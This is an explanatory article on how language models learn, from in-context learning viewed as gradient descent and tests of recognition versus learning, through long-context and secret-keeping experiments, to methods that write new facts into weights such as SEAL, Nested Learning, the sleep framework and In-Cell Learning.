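An attention layer can get the same answer without computing w. Each example's x is its key, its y is its value, and the new number, 3, is the query.

| Example | Key | Value | Query × key | Result × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
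| 1 goes with 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 goes with 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The last column adds up to 30. The layer's fixed weights scale this sum by η/N, which is 0.1, so the output is 3. Gradient descent gives the same output because it differs only in the order of operations: it adds up the examples and then multiplies by 3, while attention multiplies each example by 3 and then adds.

The layer also subtracts the first step's prediction from each example's y, which leaves 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind then adds 1.5 to the answer, for a total of 4.5, just as a second gradient step would. More layers bring the answer closer to 6.

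Von Oswald and colleagues also checked whether training finds this solution without help. They trained a single simplified layer on a large number of random linear problems, and its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. However, the match depends on assumptions that deployed language models break:

- The layer leaves out softmax, the step in ordinary attention that turns matches into proportions. With softmax, the matches of 3 and 6 become about 0.05 and 0.95, and the mixture of values is about 3.9. Such a mixture can never fall outside the range from 2 to 4, so the layer no longer computes a gradient step.
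- Each token holds an input together with its answer. In ordinary text they are separate tokens, though von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that earlier layers can learn to combine them.
- Either the layer leaves the new question out of its keys and values, or w starts close to zero.
- The layer has trained only on linear problems, whereas a language model trains on text.

*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) raises the objections about softmax and token format. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

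Even small transformers trained to learn from the prompt may not be running a general algorithm. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes experiments by Hill and colleagues on transformers that had learned to fit lines to examples in the prompt. The transformers failed on prompts from a different distribution than in training, where a real line-fitting algorithm would have kept working. Hill and colleagues think the transformers had partly memorised their training distribution. Newer theory is still confined to simple cases. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses only linear problems with normally distributed inputs, and leaves natural language to later work.

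### The context as a temporary weight update

In a transformer, a small network with its own weights, W, follows each attention layer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of the context on this network is the same as the effect of a particular change to W. If someone removed the context and made that change, the output would be identical. For a simple block without the extra connections of a full transformer, the smallest such change is

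ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where A(x) is what attention passes on for the current token x when there is no context, and δA is the difference that the context makes.

The doubling problem also illustrates this, with weights that Dherin and colleagues chose for such cases. The network after the attention layer has two weights, [0, −1], and the question enters as the pair (3, 0). With no examples, attention passes this pair on unchanged, and the output is 0×3 − 1×0 = 0. With the two examples in the context, attention subtracts 0.3 × (1, 2) and 0.6 × (2, 4), which leaves (1.5, −3), and the output is 3. The formula gives a weight change of [1, 0], so a network with weights [1, −1] and no examples also outputs 1×3 − 1×0 = 3. The first weight goes from 0 to 1, as w did in the gradient step.

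Dherin and colleagues' theorem is far more general than von Oswald and colleagues' construction. It covers ordinary softmax attention with any text as context, and a more complicated version covers full transformers. But its generality makes it weak evidence of learning, because the equivalence also holds for a meaningless context or an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that any series of weight changes can be written as steps of gradient descent on a suitable measure of error, so the resemblance to training follows partly from algebra.

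They also stress that the hardware never computes the changed weights. Each token would generally need a different change, so no single set of adjusted weights describes the model as it reads a prompt. In-context learning therefore still doesn't count as learning if learning is defined as a change in the weights.

### Proofs and behavioral tests

The three accounts can all be true because they describe different things. Xie and colleagues describe the best prediction for a certain kind of text, von Oswald and colleagues describe one way for layers to compute a prediction, and Dherin and colleagues redescribe whatever the layers compute. Von Oswald and colleagues' proof shows that an architecture close to the real one can perform gradient descent, but not that GPT-3 or any later language model does so.

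Behavioral tests measure whether examples in the prompt improve a real language model's answers, but a model that recognises a task could get the same score as one that learns it. Researchers have therefore designed tests on which recognition and learning should produce different results.

### Random labels and private messages

One such test replaces the examples' correct labels with random ones. If examples only help a model recognise a familiar task, this should reduce accuracy only slightly. In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that random labels barely reduced accuracy, and concluded that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt.

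Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the test with more examples and a more sensitive measure, the probability each model gave to the correct label. They used open models of up to 70 billion weights on nine classification tasks. For the sentiment of film reviews, their largest model typically gave the correct label about 1.7 times as much probability after examples with true labels as after examples with random ones. A difference like this may not show up in accuracy, which changes only when a different label becomes the most probable.

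They also built a task that no model could have seen in training. Two of the researchers took private messages they had sent each other and tested whether models could identify who wrote each one. With enough labelled messages in the prompt, the models did significantly better than chance. Training had probably given the models a general idea of how writing styles differ, but they could only have learned these two people's styles from the prompt.

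Kossen and colleagues still found that the models differed from an ideal learning algorithm in two ways. An ideal algorithm would follow the labels if it had enough examples, and it would give every example equal weight. When the labels contradicted a preference from pretraining, as when positive reviews were labelled "negative", the models' performance improved at first, then levelled off. The models also relied more on examples near the end of the prompt. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason for such limits. On an unfamiliar task, in-context learning tended to apply whichever function from pretraining had the lowest error on the new problem. A model that works this way can adapt to a prompt only within the range of what it has already learned.

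### De Wynter's study of nine tasks

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, approaches the question through a formal definition from computer science. In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In de Wynter's version, an unknown rule c gives every input x a label of 0 or 1, and a learner f sees labelled examples drawn from a distribution P. The learner's error on a dataset D is the share of items it labels wrongly:

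error(f, D) = (1/|D|) Σ 1[f(x) ≠ c(x)]

The learner has learned the rule if its error on a new dataset E, drawn from a distribution Q, is very likely to be small:

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

For example, if ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner must have at least a 99 percent chance of getting no more than 5 percent of the items wrong. "Approximately" refers to the error allowed by ε, and "probably" refers to the chance of failure allowed by δ.

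The definition does not require the learner to store what it has learned in its weights. A frozen model together with the examples in its prompt can therefore be the learner f, and de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning. This argument shows that the definition can apply to in-context learning, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given model meets it on a given task.

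De Wynter also requires the learner to succeed for any Q, including one that differs from P. In textbook PAC learning, the training and test examples come from the same distribution, so a model could meet the textbook requirement and fail this one. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) had already adapted the PAC definition to a frozen model, in a form that depends on the distribution of the model's pretraining data.

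De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each. The nine tasks used artificial strings, mazes and symbols so that the models would have to rely on the examples rather than their knowledge of language. The prompts contained up to 100 examples. Some had only examples, some added a description of the task, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought). De Wynter deliberately mislabelled about 5 percent of the items, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95 percent.

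The table gives accuracy in percent. Each task's average is for the prompt style and number of examples that worked best. For three tasks, the average leaves out models that ran out of tokens. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of three conventional methods: a decision tree, nearest neighbors and a small neural network.

| Task | Average of the models | Best single model | Conventional method |
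|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Pattern matching: does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Reversal: is one string the other backwards? | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Stack: do these operations give this final string? | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Vending machine: is the final balance right? | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Maze: do these moves join two parts of a path? | 77 | 83 | Not tested |
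| Maze: do these moves lead to the exit? | 63 | 70 | Not tested |
| Hamiltonian path: does the route visit every point once? | 89 | 93 | Not tested |
| Vending machine: calculate the final balance | 16 | 20 | Not tested |

More examples raised accuracy in every prompt style, and the best averages usually came with 50 to 100 examples, far more than "few-shot" suggests. The largest gain was in joining two parts of a maze path, where accuracy with examples alone rose from 9 percent with two examples to 77 percent with 100. Part of that gain came from learning the answer format. The task is a yes-or-no question, so guessing would score about 50 percent, and a score of 9 percent means that the scoring software could not read most of the answers.

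De Wynter found that the wording of the instructions mattered less as the number of examples grew. With enough examples, the models did about as well even when random words replaced the instructions. Changing the order of the examples also made little difference. The models were getting the task from the examples, as a learner should.

The main evidence against robust learning comes from test items that differed from the examples. De Wynter generated test sets at five distances from the example distribution, and average accuracy declined with distance for every model. Chain-of-thought prompts had the best scores on four of the tasks but lost accuracy fastest, with a fitted slope of −1.4 compared with −0.4 for prompts that contained only examples. De Wynter concludes that the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt and don't fully identify the rule behind them. However, most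 of the declines were slight, and they count as failures to learn only under the stricter version of the definition.

Performance also varied a lot between similar tasks. Pattern matching and the maze-exit task both need only a simple machine with a fixed number of states, yet average accuracy on the two differed by 31 points. Accuracy at calculating the vending machine's balance hardly improved no matter how many examples the prompt included, which de Wynter regards as a complete failure to learn.

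Conventional methods beat the language models' average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tested them, but beat the best single model only on parity. The conventional methods had the advantage of training on 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100. The conventional methods also lost accuracy on shifted test data, except on parity, so this weakness is not unique to in-context learning.

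De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real but not robust, which is a fair conclusion for these four models. All of them are now old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but to show the same kinds of weakness. Later experiments have compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same material, and have followed models through long series of tasks.

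### Tests with long contexts

De Wynter's prompts were short by current standards. A model with a million-token context window could in principle learn from thousands of examples, if it can use everything in the window.

The strongest models can now easily find a stated fact in a long text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, the standard test of long contexts, as largely saturated, meaning that leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Other systems still struggle with much shorter texts. In *General Decision Models* (2026), Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, fell from 93.5 percent accuracy on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 percent at around 20,000. Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 all did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the text, much as Janik found with the far smaller GPT-J.

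In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested two abilities that require more than finding a sentence in the input. State tracking means following a series of changes to the final result, as in the game where someone hides balls under cups and swaps the cups. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many observations, for example to predict a chess player's next move from a long record of past games. They ran 30 models on 12 sets of problems, with inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

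At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other leading models in the study found facts almost perfectly. They were often no better than a naive strategy, such as guessing, at tracking cups, piles of coins and orders in a market. At 128,000 tokens, the best open models scored above 90 percent on finding facts but scored close to or below the naive strategies on the new tracking tests. Some models lost up to 80 percent of their original score when inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

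Pattern learning declined even though each extra observation adds evidence and should make the prediction easier. De Wynter's models improved with up to 100 examples, but LEAPS shows that the benefit can reverse when the record becomes very long. Models trained to reason before answering often did worse than the versions without that training. Some reached their output token limit without making much progress, and others oversimplified the problem.

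How well a model uses a long prompt depends on the question as well as the prompt's length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) describes tests of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 that included artificial texts with a fixed length of 128,000 tokens. Models that did well on the basic versions of the tasks scored much lower when the researchers made the questions harder.

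These scores are for models working from the text alone. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the state-tracking problems with code, because many real situations cannot be reduced to a program. A model could track the cups easily in a product that let it write and run a short program.

### Keeping a secret

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that long-context tests are a poor measure of working memory because all the necessary information is in the prompt. People in psychology experiments usually see items one at a time and have to hold them in mind, whereas a model can look back at the whole list. A better test is to ask the model to think of a number between one and ten without revealing it. If the model then says the number is not 4, it may have another number in mind or none at all.

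*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model that receives only the conversation cannot guarantee correct replies about a secret word that isn't in it. Suppose that a model hosts a game of Hangman, that the board shows "_ a _ e", and that the secret word could be "cake" or "game". The player guesses G. If the word is "game", the model must fill in the first letter, and if it is "cake", the model must say no. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the probabilities of the model's possible replies are the same too. These probabilities cannot guarantee the right reply for both words.

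This proof applies to any system whose replies depend only on the public conversation, not just to simplified transformers, and regardless of the model's size. The key-value cache doesn't get around it, because the server can recompute the cache from the same conversation. The theorem rules out remembering a freely chosen word, but a model could still play consistently by working out the word from the opening message with a fixed procedure. It would then get the same word on every turn, but it could not choose a different word after an identical opening.

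Baldelli and colleagues also devised a behavioral test. They stopped each game before the word was certain and continued it in several separate copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the board. A model with a real secret should say yes only to the word it revealed. Ordinary chat models failed regardless of size, as did models with several existing memory systems, which are designed to store and retrieve facts from the conversation rather than keep a hidden choice. Baldelli and colleagues saw similar failures in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps, running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Sonnet 4.5.

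In a more practical version, the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. Without a fixed illness behind the answers, the model may give symptoms that fit several diseases, and the student has no way of noticing.

Giving the model a private notepad solved the problem. The software saves notes the user cannot see and adds them to the prompt on every turn. Keeping the model's hidden reasoning in the context also works but uses far more tokens. Some of Anthropic's models now keep their reasoning from earlier turns, so the proof no longer covers every chat product.

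### Whether the context is a working memory

The context can still count as a working memory despite the poor results on long texts. Human working memory holds only a few items and is prone to error, but psychologists accept that people have one. A model that loses track of cups after thousands of swaps has tracked them for longer than any person could without writing the positions down.

A more serious objection is that working memory, as the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch described it, both holds and manipulates information. The context only holds text, and the model manipulates it each time it runs. The closest match to working memory is therefore the context and the running model together. LEAPS shows that this combination is much better at holding information than at updating it.

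The Hangman results show a stricter limit on the context as a working memory, which is that it can hold only information written in it, including any private notes or reasoning that the product preserves. A model that receives only the public conversation cannot keep an unwritten free choice from one turn to the next, as a person can when keeping a number in mind.

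## Experiments that write new information into the weights

A developer might fine-tune a model on Maria's transcript to try to put her sister's wedding date into the weights, so that the model could use the date without having it in the prompt. Researchers have tested how flexibly models can use facts learned this way, and how much earlier knowledge they lose in the process.

### How an update stores one fact and damages another

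Fine-tuning on plain text uses the same measure of error as pretraining, the average of −log p(actual next token). Suppose the text is "Maria's sister is getting married on 14 June", and the model gives "June" a probability of 0.1. The error for that token is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. After enough steps of gradient descent, the probability might be 0.9 and the error about 0.1. Small changes to many weights together make "June" likely at this point in the sentence.

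The same weights also produce the model's other answers, so training on a new fact can change those answers too. This happens even in a single artificial neuron that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose its weights are 1 and 0, so it correctly gives 1 for the input (1, 0), and it now has to be trained to give 1.6 for (0.6, 0.8). It currently gives 0.6, so the error is 1. A gradient step changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times that weight's input. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 1.6 and 0.8, and the neuron gives exactly 1.6 for the new input. But its output for the old input has also risen from 1 to 1.6.

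How much damage the step does depends on how much the two inputs overlap:

change in old output = learning rate × error × (x_old · x_new)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which here gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the new input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the update would have left the old fact intact. In a language model, different sentences produce overlapping inputs to the same layer, so updates interfere with one another. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this a collision between new and old knowledge. Researchers call severe loss of old knowledge catastrophic forgetting.

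The neuron could have stored both facts, since weights of 1 and 1.25 give the right answer to each. The gradient step did not reach these weights because it used only the error on the new fact.

### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned on a statement such as "B's mother is A" could not then answer "Who is A's son?" They called this the reversal curse. It may happen because, when a training sentence gives a name and then a description, the training error measures how well the model predicts the description from the name, but not the name from the description.

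Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used Berglund and colleagues' 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". In the training data, some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, while others appeared in both orders. The test gave the model descriptions from the first group and measured which of four names the model assigned the highest probability.

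The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, while guessing would score 25 percent. It had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence, so it always preferred names that had followed a description during training, whatever the question was. The original model answered almost every question correctly when Lampinen and colleagues put the entire dataset in its context.

### The same facts in training and in the context

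Lampinen and colleagues then ran a broader comparison, giving a model the same material either through fine-tuning or in the context. They replaced real nouns with invented words so that the model could not use knowledge from pretraining. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because the documents repeated one another and the model performed worse with very long inputs.

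| Dataset | Training material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 3,600 short descriptions | Name the person described | Fine-tuning near zero, context near perfect |
| Comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in 10 examples | Choose the correct reversal | Context somewhat better |
| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Choose what follows about troff and yomp | Fine-tuning above chance, context much better |
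| Invented hierarchy | 2,200 documents about 110 categories of animals and objects | Reversals, deductions and facts about barely described categories | Context moderately better overall, with little advantage on the barely described categories |

After fine-tuning on the invented hierarchy, the model did better than chance on reversals, which qualifies the original finding. It could probably infer some answers indirectly from other facts. If the training text says that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model can use the second fact to help work out what kind of animal an eagle is.

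Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by first having a model read the training data in its context and write new sentences based on it, including paraphrases, reversals and conclusions that combined several documents. They then fine-tuned on the original data plus these new sentences. This did about as well as putting everything in the context on the celebrity test, and better on parts of the hierarchy. The model had made the inferences while the facts were in its context, and training then stored the results.

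The reversal curse therefore still occurs when a developer fine-tunes a model on isolated statements that all run in one direction, but it is not a fixed limit on what the weights can hold. The comparison used an older model and scored the probabilities of ready-made answers, so it did not test whether a model could work out a reversal by reasoning before it replied. One sentence in one transcript is poor training material for Maria's date, because a model might learn to complete that sentence and still be unable to say who is getting married on 14 June.

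### Forgetting in language models, and its remedies

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews measurements of forgetting in language models. In one study, fine-tuning models on a series of instruction tasks reduced their domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the losses were greater in larger models, over a range of 1 to 7 billion weights. On the TRACE benchmark, training on new tasks one after another also weakened models' safety training and their ability to follow instructions.

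After fine-tuning, a model can score worse on an old task even though its weights still hold the information it needs. Zheng and colleagues found that this happens when the model no longer applies what it knows in the right way, and they call it spurious forgetting. The model can recover the lost performance, and keeping the lowest layers fixed during training largely prevents the problem.

In an article about Google's work on the problem, IBM divides the standard remedies into three groups. All of them can be tried on the two-weight neuron.

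**Replay** mixes old material with the new. If the neuron is trained on both facts in turn, it settles on the weights 1 and 1.25 and gets both right. In an experiment that Hou and colleagues describe, models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned new bodies of text with almost no loss of performance on the original kind. Their training included a small share of the old text and raised the learning rate again at the start of the new phase. But replay requires the developer to keep the old data, which may be private.

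**Protecting important weights** makes some weights harder to change. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, came from DeepMind in 2017. It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The neuron's old fact depends only on the first weight, so with a strong penalty on that weight, training mostly changes the second, and the weights again end near 1 and 1.25. This method needs no old data, but a network that has learned a lot has fewer weights that can change without damaging what it learned before.

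**Adding new weights** leaves the old ones frozen. The neuron could get a third weight that is active only for the new input. Chen and colleagues judge that this approach could almost eliminate forgetting but would make responses slightly slower. Separate weights also make it harder for old and new tasks to benefit each other, and the system needs a way to select which weights to use for each input.

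Hou and colleagues report that models forget less when they train on their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, than when they train on text from other sources, which tends to change their original behavior more.

### Training on self-generated text

SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, trains a model to write its own training text. The model reads a passage and writes several pieces of training text based on it. The software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each piece, then tests the copy without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that improved the copies.

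*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares SEAL with ordinary fine-tuning on SQuAD, a set of questions about short factual passages. A model trained on one passage with SEAL answered 46.7 percent of the questions correctly, 13 percentage points more than a model fine-tuned without generated text. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a model can use a fact more flexibly after training on several versions of it. But SEAL takes a lot of computation, because every candidate text needs its own fine-tuning run. Repeating the process for passage after passage can also cause catastrophic forgetting.

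### Nested Learning

Other researchers have redesigned the model so that parts of it keep learning during use. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), Google's announcement of one such approach, describes a model as a set of smaller optimisation problems, one inside another, each with its own rate of change.

In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the small networks after the attention layers never change once training ends. Nested Learning adds a chain of networks that update at rates between these extremes, which Google calls a continuum memory system. One network might collect gradients over 1,000 steps of input before updating its weights, while the next updates every 10,000 steps. The faster networks adapt to recent material, and the slower ones change only in response to patterns that persist.

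Google built a prototype called Hope to test the idea. Some of Hope's weights change as it reads, so unlike a standard deployed model, it is not stateless. According to IBM's article, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several other designs, and was more accurate on tests of common-sense reasoning. It also outperformed two rival designs, Mamba 2 and TTT, at finding facts in long texts.

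Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the magazine that these results do not solve the problem of forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues largely agree, and in their later paper they say that Hope only postpones forgetting, because it moves knowledge into slower blocks without adding capacity to store it. A slow block that receives several rounds of new material before it updates can still overwrite what it held.

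### The sleep framework

Behrouz and colleagues address this problem by alternating between two phases. While "awake", the model takes in new text and its fast blocks change. While "asleep", it receives little or no new input, moves recent information into slower blocks and then trains on text it has generated. The paper appeared in June 2026, and the Google Research blog post *The sleep framework* presented the method on 27 October.

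The first stage of sleep, called memory consolidation, happens just before an update that would overwrite part of what a fast block holds:

1. The software calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student already has the fast block's new weights, so it is about to lose some of what the teacher knows. It also has a small set of unused weights in the next, slower block.
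3. The software trains only this small set, until the student's predictions resemble the teacher's. The student also sees the beginnings of texts that the teacher wrote and earns a reward for continuing them as the teacher did, in meaning and in wording.
4. The software applies the fast block's update, switches on the new weights in the slower block, and clears the temporary weights that earlier rounds of sleep had added to the fast block.

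The old weights in the slower block stay frozen, so the method combines new weights with a form of replay in which the model supplies the examples. The added weights take up little space because they form two thin matrices instead of a full square one. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, a full matrix has 16.8 million weights, while two matrices with an inner width of 64 have about 524,000 in total. In practice, the model contains these weights from the start, and the software masks them until a sleep phase needs them.

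The second stage, called dreaming, extends SEAL. The model writes training texts about recent material. For each text, the software activates a randomly chosen group of weights, which mixes in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the texts that would change the model most, plus a few random ones for variety, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. As in SEAL, the model receives a reward when its text improves the copy.

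The SQuAD test shows how much each stage contributes. Each score is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its context, after training on either one passage or 200 together. The 200 passages came with 974 questions.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without generated text | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
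| Sleep with four levels of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of sleep's gain in learning facts from documents comes from dreaming. Without dreaming, the score on one passage is only about 2 points above ordinary fine-tuning. The full method beats SEAL by 2 to 3 points, a modest improvement.

The case for consolidation depends more on a test with Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the model had not seen in pretraining. Learning from the context worked well when the model studied each language separately, but a model that relied on the context alone lost most of what it had gained when it studied one after the other. Hope with three stages of consolidation translated almost as well as when it had studied the languages separately. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than learning from the context on at least one of the languages. In another experiment, models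 with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights learned text categories one group at a time, such as the 77 types of request that bank customers make. Hope with consolidation was more accurate than the other methods tested, including elastic weight consolidation.

Several of the other results are weaker evidence about memory. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule, sleep succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80 percent) and SEAL in 29 (72.5 percent). The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, sleep raised the score of the open model Qwen3-8B from 73.8 to 79.2 percent, but the model still reached 78.2 percent without the added weights. On BABILong, a benchmark with facts hidden in very long texts, Hope stayed accurate up to 10 million tokens, but only after fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training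 material.

Each training step in sleep takes about four times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. But Behrouz and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as sleep to match its scores in three mathematics competitions.

A separate paper by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, also titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, applies the idea to the key-value cache. Their model makes several passes over its recent context, stores what it can in a set of fast-changing weights, and then clears the cache. This extra work happens during sleep, so replies take no longer. Unlike an ordinary cache, the fast-changing weights retain information after the text has left the context.

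### Learning without changing the released file

Fine-tuning and the sleep framework both produce a model that differs from the one the developer released, which is inconvenient for organisations that have tested or certified a particular file. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to add information while keeping the original file exactly recoverable.

The method uses the rounding in compressed models. Developers often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values. If 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are neighbouring values, any weight between 0.3 and 0.5 rounds to 0.4. Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell. If training moves the weight from 0.4 to 0.43, the model behaves slightly differently, but the weight still rounds to 0.4. Small shifts like this, spread over billions of weights, can hold new information. A separate file stores the shifts, and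 subtracting them restores the original model.

To make sure that no weight leaves its cell, Liu and colleagues write each one as

w = ŵ + M tanh(z)

where ŵ is the released value, M is the largest shift allowed, and z is the quantity that training adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so training can push z as far as it likes without moving the weight by more than M.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on compressed versions of the open model families Qwen3 and Gemma. The models learned 83 to 99 percent of a collection of real facts. On questions about obscure subjects from the PopQA dataset, they correctly answered 78 to 88 percent of those the released versions had got wrong, without looking anything up. They could also combine two new facts from separate training sentences, at about twice the rate they managed with similar facts from pretraining, so in this test they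 did more than recite those sentences.

A falling training error did not reliably show that a model had learned anything useful. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on eight programming libraries one at a time, accuracy rose by about 10.7 points on the libraries that were largely unfamiliar to it but by only 2.7 points on the most familiar one, although the training error there fell normally.

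The models still forgot earlier facts when they learned several sets in sequence. After five later updates, one model retained 19.3 percent of what it had learned from the first set. Replaying samples of the earlier material raised this to 84.8 percent. Even with replay, the model recalled 31.0 percent of 3,000 facts when it learned them in stages, compared with 61.2 percent when it trained on all of them at once.

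The cells also fill up. Liu and colleagues taught a model with 1.7 billion weights one set of facts after another, and estimate that the cells' total capacity was 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first set used. An operator can make more room by rounding the altered weights to a new set of stored values, but this creates a new file. With replay and regular renewals, a model with 8 billion weights kept at least 92.8 percent of what it had learned from each earlier set, but it became worse at learning new sets. In one run, the share of new facts it learned fell from 76 to 38 percent over six sets. Over a full cycle, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 13.7 points.

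The unchanged file guarantees only that an operator can always identify and restore the version that passed the original tests. The model that answers users includes the shifts, so it can behave differently, and Liu and colleagues say explicitly that the test results do not carry over to it.

### From small open models to products

These experiments show that researchers can write new facts into the weights of a released model, and the model can then use many of them even when they are not in its context. This counts as learning even by the strict definition. Of these systems, Hope comes closest to remembering as the causal theory defines it, because processing an input can itself change its weights and leave a trace.

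None of this happens in an ordinary deployed model unless the operator builds it in. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, notes that Google's post on the sleep framework doesn't mention deployment and that the new facts came from documents, not from conversations with users. The framework's reasoning tests used Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights, not Google's Gemini.

The results may not extend to leading products, partly because of model size. In the measurements that Hou and colleagues review, forgetting worsened as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights. Liu and colleagues got their method to work on a model with 27 billion weights, but in a single run the model recalled only about a quarter of the facts, roughly the same share as a 1.7-billion-weight model using a simpler version of the method.

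Products also have requirements that laboratory tests leave out. A provider uses one set of weights to serve many people, so a date learned from Maria's conversation could turn up in a stranger's. Giving each user a separate set of changes would avoid this, but the provider would have to store, test and load all of them. Goodhart adds that companies rely on static weights to build trust, because a system that worked yesterday should work today. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because removing one fact from the weights without harming others is an open research problem.

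Product names can obscure whether a system changes its weights or its stored notes. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature that reviews past sessions between tasks, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises what the system has saved. The feature shares a name with Google's method, but it rewrites the stored notes, not the weights.

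## Experiments that compare learning in the context with learning in the weights

An agent, in the engineering sense of a model that acts through tools in a loop, may work on hundreds of related tasks, such as fixing bugs in one company's software. To improve the agent, a developer can copy records of past tasks into its context without changing its weights, or keep training the weights as the work goes on. Several groups compared these approaches in 2026, during a debate about whether AI systems need weight updates to learn a job.

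### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence from language models "a huge huge problem". He compared a model to a series of saxophone students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves, so that the next has to play from written notes on what went wrong. Patel's video editors got better by noticing many small things, which he doubted a text summary could capture. Even in programming, he found that Anthropic's agent Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as people do.

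Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that its host, Dwarkesh Patel, was right to stress continual learning. Sutskever said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines that a superintelligent system would be something like a brilliant 15-year-old and would still have to learn each job after deployment.

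Researchers at Anthropic expected the problem to be easier. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that some evidence supported this view. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that developers need no special solution, because larger versions of existing systems will learn in a way that is indistinguishable from human learning.

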